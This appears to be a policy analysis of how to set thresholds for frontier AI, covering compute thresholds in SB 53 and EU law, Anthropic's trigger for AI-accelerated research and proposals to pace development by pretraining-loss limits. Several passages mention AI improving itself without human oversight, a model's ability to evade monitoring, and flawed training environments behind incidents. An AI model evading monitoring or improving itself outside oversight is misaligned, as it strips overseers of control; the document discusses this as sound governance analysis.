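Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, which is a serious problem for California's compute threshold. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer under SB 53, because training one model above the threshold is enough and its largest models may have passed it. But the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would not cover a powerful model trained with less compute than the threshold. Nesov's revised guess for Opus 4, 7.3 × 10^25 operations, is above the European threshold but below California's.

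The drafters could have used a forecast of algorithmic progress to see how quickly their compute threshold would become outdated. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. If it falls threefold a year, the same drop will take about 25 months. To keep covering the same capability, a legislature would have to cut its threshold tenfold every year or two.

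Lowering the compute threshold enough to include an efficient frontier model will also bring in many ordinary ones. By Kumar and Manning's forecast, a hundred or more models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and many of those will be well behind the frontier by then.

Both laws allow for corrections. The European Commission can change its threshold and designate particular models below it, and SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027. Estimates of algorithmic progress are valuable here because an official has to choose a threshold and can revise it. Lawmakers could also rely more on a company's total spending on AI research. Compared with the size of one training run, this spending is harder to reduce without falling behind and easier for outsiders to estimate.

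### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety policy, has a trigger closer to what forecasters worry about. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic will have reached "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when it observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI's automation of that research must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to growth in compute or other inputs.

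Anthropic did not report a doubling in its August risk report, as Benzinga noted. In early November, in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, after reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

The published data cannot settle whether the true figure is above Anthropic's threshold of 2. METR's estimate is 1.9, and if we read its 95% interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. The estimate is so close to the threshold that changing the baseline or including other companies' models can move it to either side.

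Any threshold for a noisy quantity needs a rule for such cases. A company could act when its best estimate passes 2, or when it can no longer rule out 2, and these rules could trigger many months apart. The better rule depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed alarm. With the funder's payoffs, a 40% chance would be enough to act on.

Because the policy uses the word "expect", a forecast can trigger it before anyone has measured a doubling, which gives more time to respond. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a measurement, and the company making it would also bear the burden of responding. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If these evaluators could publish a yes-or-no judgement on whether the threshold is met, outsiders would not need to see the confidential evidence.

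### Pacing by measured limits

In late 2026, AI companies began to discuss pacing, or deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed. The article stresses how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree.

Pachocki proposes common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The milestone might be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

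This design does not require predicting a date. If progress speeds up, developers reach the limit and stop sooner. A fixed waiting period does not adjust in this way. If progress is twice as fast, a 90-day pause holds back twice as much progress but gives safety researchers the same 90 days to deal with it.

Someone still has to decide where to set the limit. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Setting the limit at 0.70 therefore means betting that models with a loss just above that are safe enough to study. It would help most to forecast what a model with a given loss could do after all its later training.

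A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who is unsure that loss is the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A company that finds a better pretraining method can do more under a compute limit, but it would reach a loss limit sooner.

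Comparing companies is harder. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any shared limit. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. They worry more about deliberate gaming, which auditors might have to detect by reading a company's training algorithms and data.

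Kaplan supports pacing and wants to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, but objects to basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, and some evidence supports this concern. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

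That list is better but harder to turn into a limit. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate the last item, and its estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3. Companies could use loss as an early limit, which they can check within a day, and use the slower measurements to decide whether to go further.

Unused progress can also build up under a limit. Larsen and colleagues expect companies to keep finding better algorithms that the limit stops them from using in pretraining. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a six-month limit would leave an unused gain of about 2.4-fold. A company could apply that gain at once when the limit ended, and someone who stole the algorithms could apply it sooner. Larsen and colleagues would still support the proposal, because the delay gives people time to prepare and the limit might last or rise only gradually. But they think existing pretrained models may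 already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a loss limit alone would not work for long. They would add limits on pretraining research itself.

Another approach is to restrict the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which activities this would cover. The definition has to slow progress substantially, still work if companies relabel what they do, and be simple enough for experts to agree on. They exempt some activities because counting everything an AI company does would meet all three requirements but leave no compute for safety research or for giving outsiders access to models. When in doubt, they count an activity as capabilities work.

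How much such a restriction would slow algorithmic progress depends on Barnett's question of how far extra thinking can replace experiments. Suppose the research production function holds, research labour stays constant, and duplicated effort is ignored. If labour has a weight of two-thirds, halving experiment compute slows algorithmic progress by 21%, and negotiators who want to halve the pace of progress would need to cut that compute by almost 90%. If labour has a weight of one-third, the slowdown is 37% and the required cut is about 65%. If extra thinking cannot replace experiments at all, halving experiment compute halves the pace of progress.
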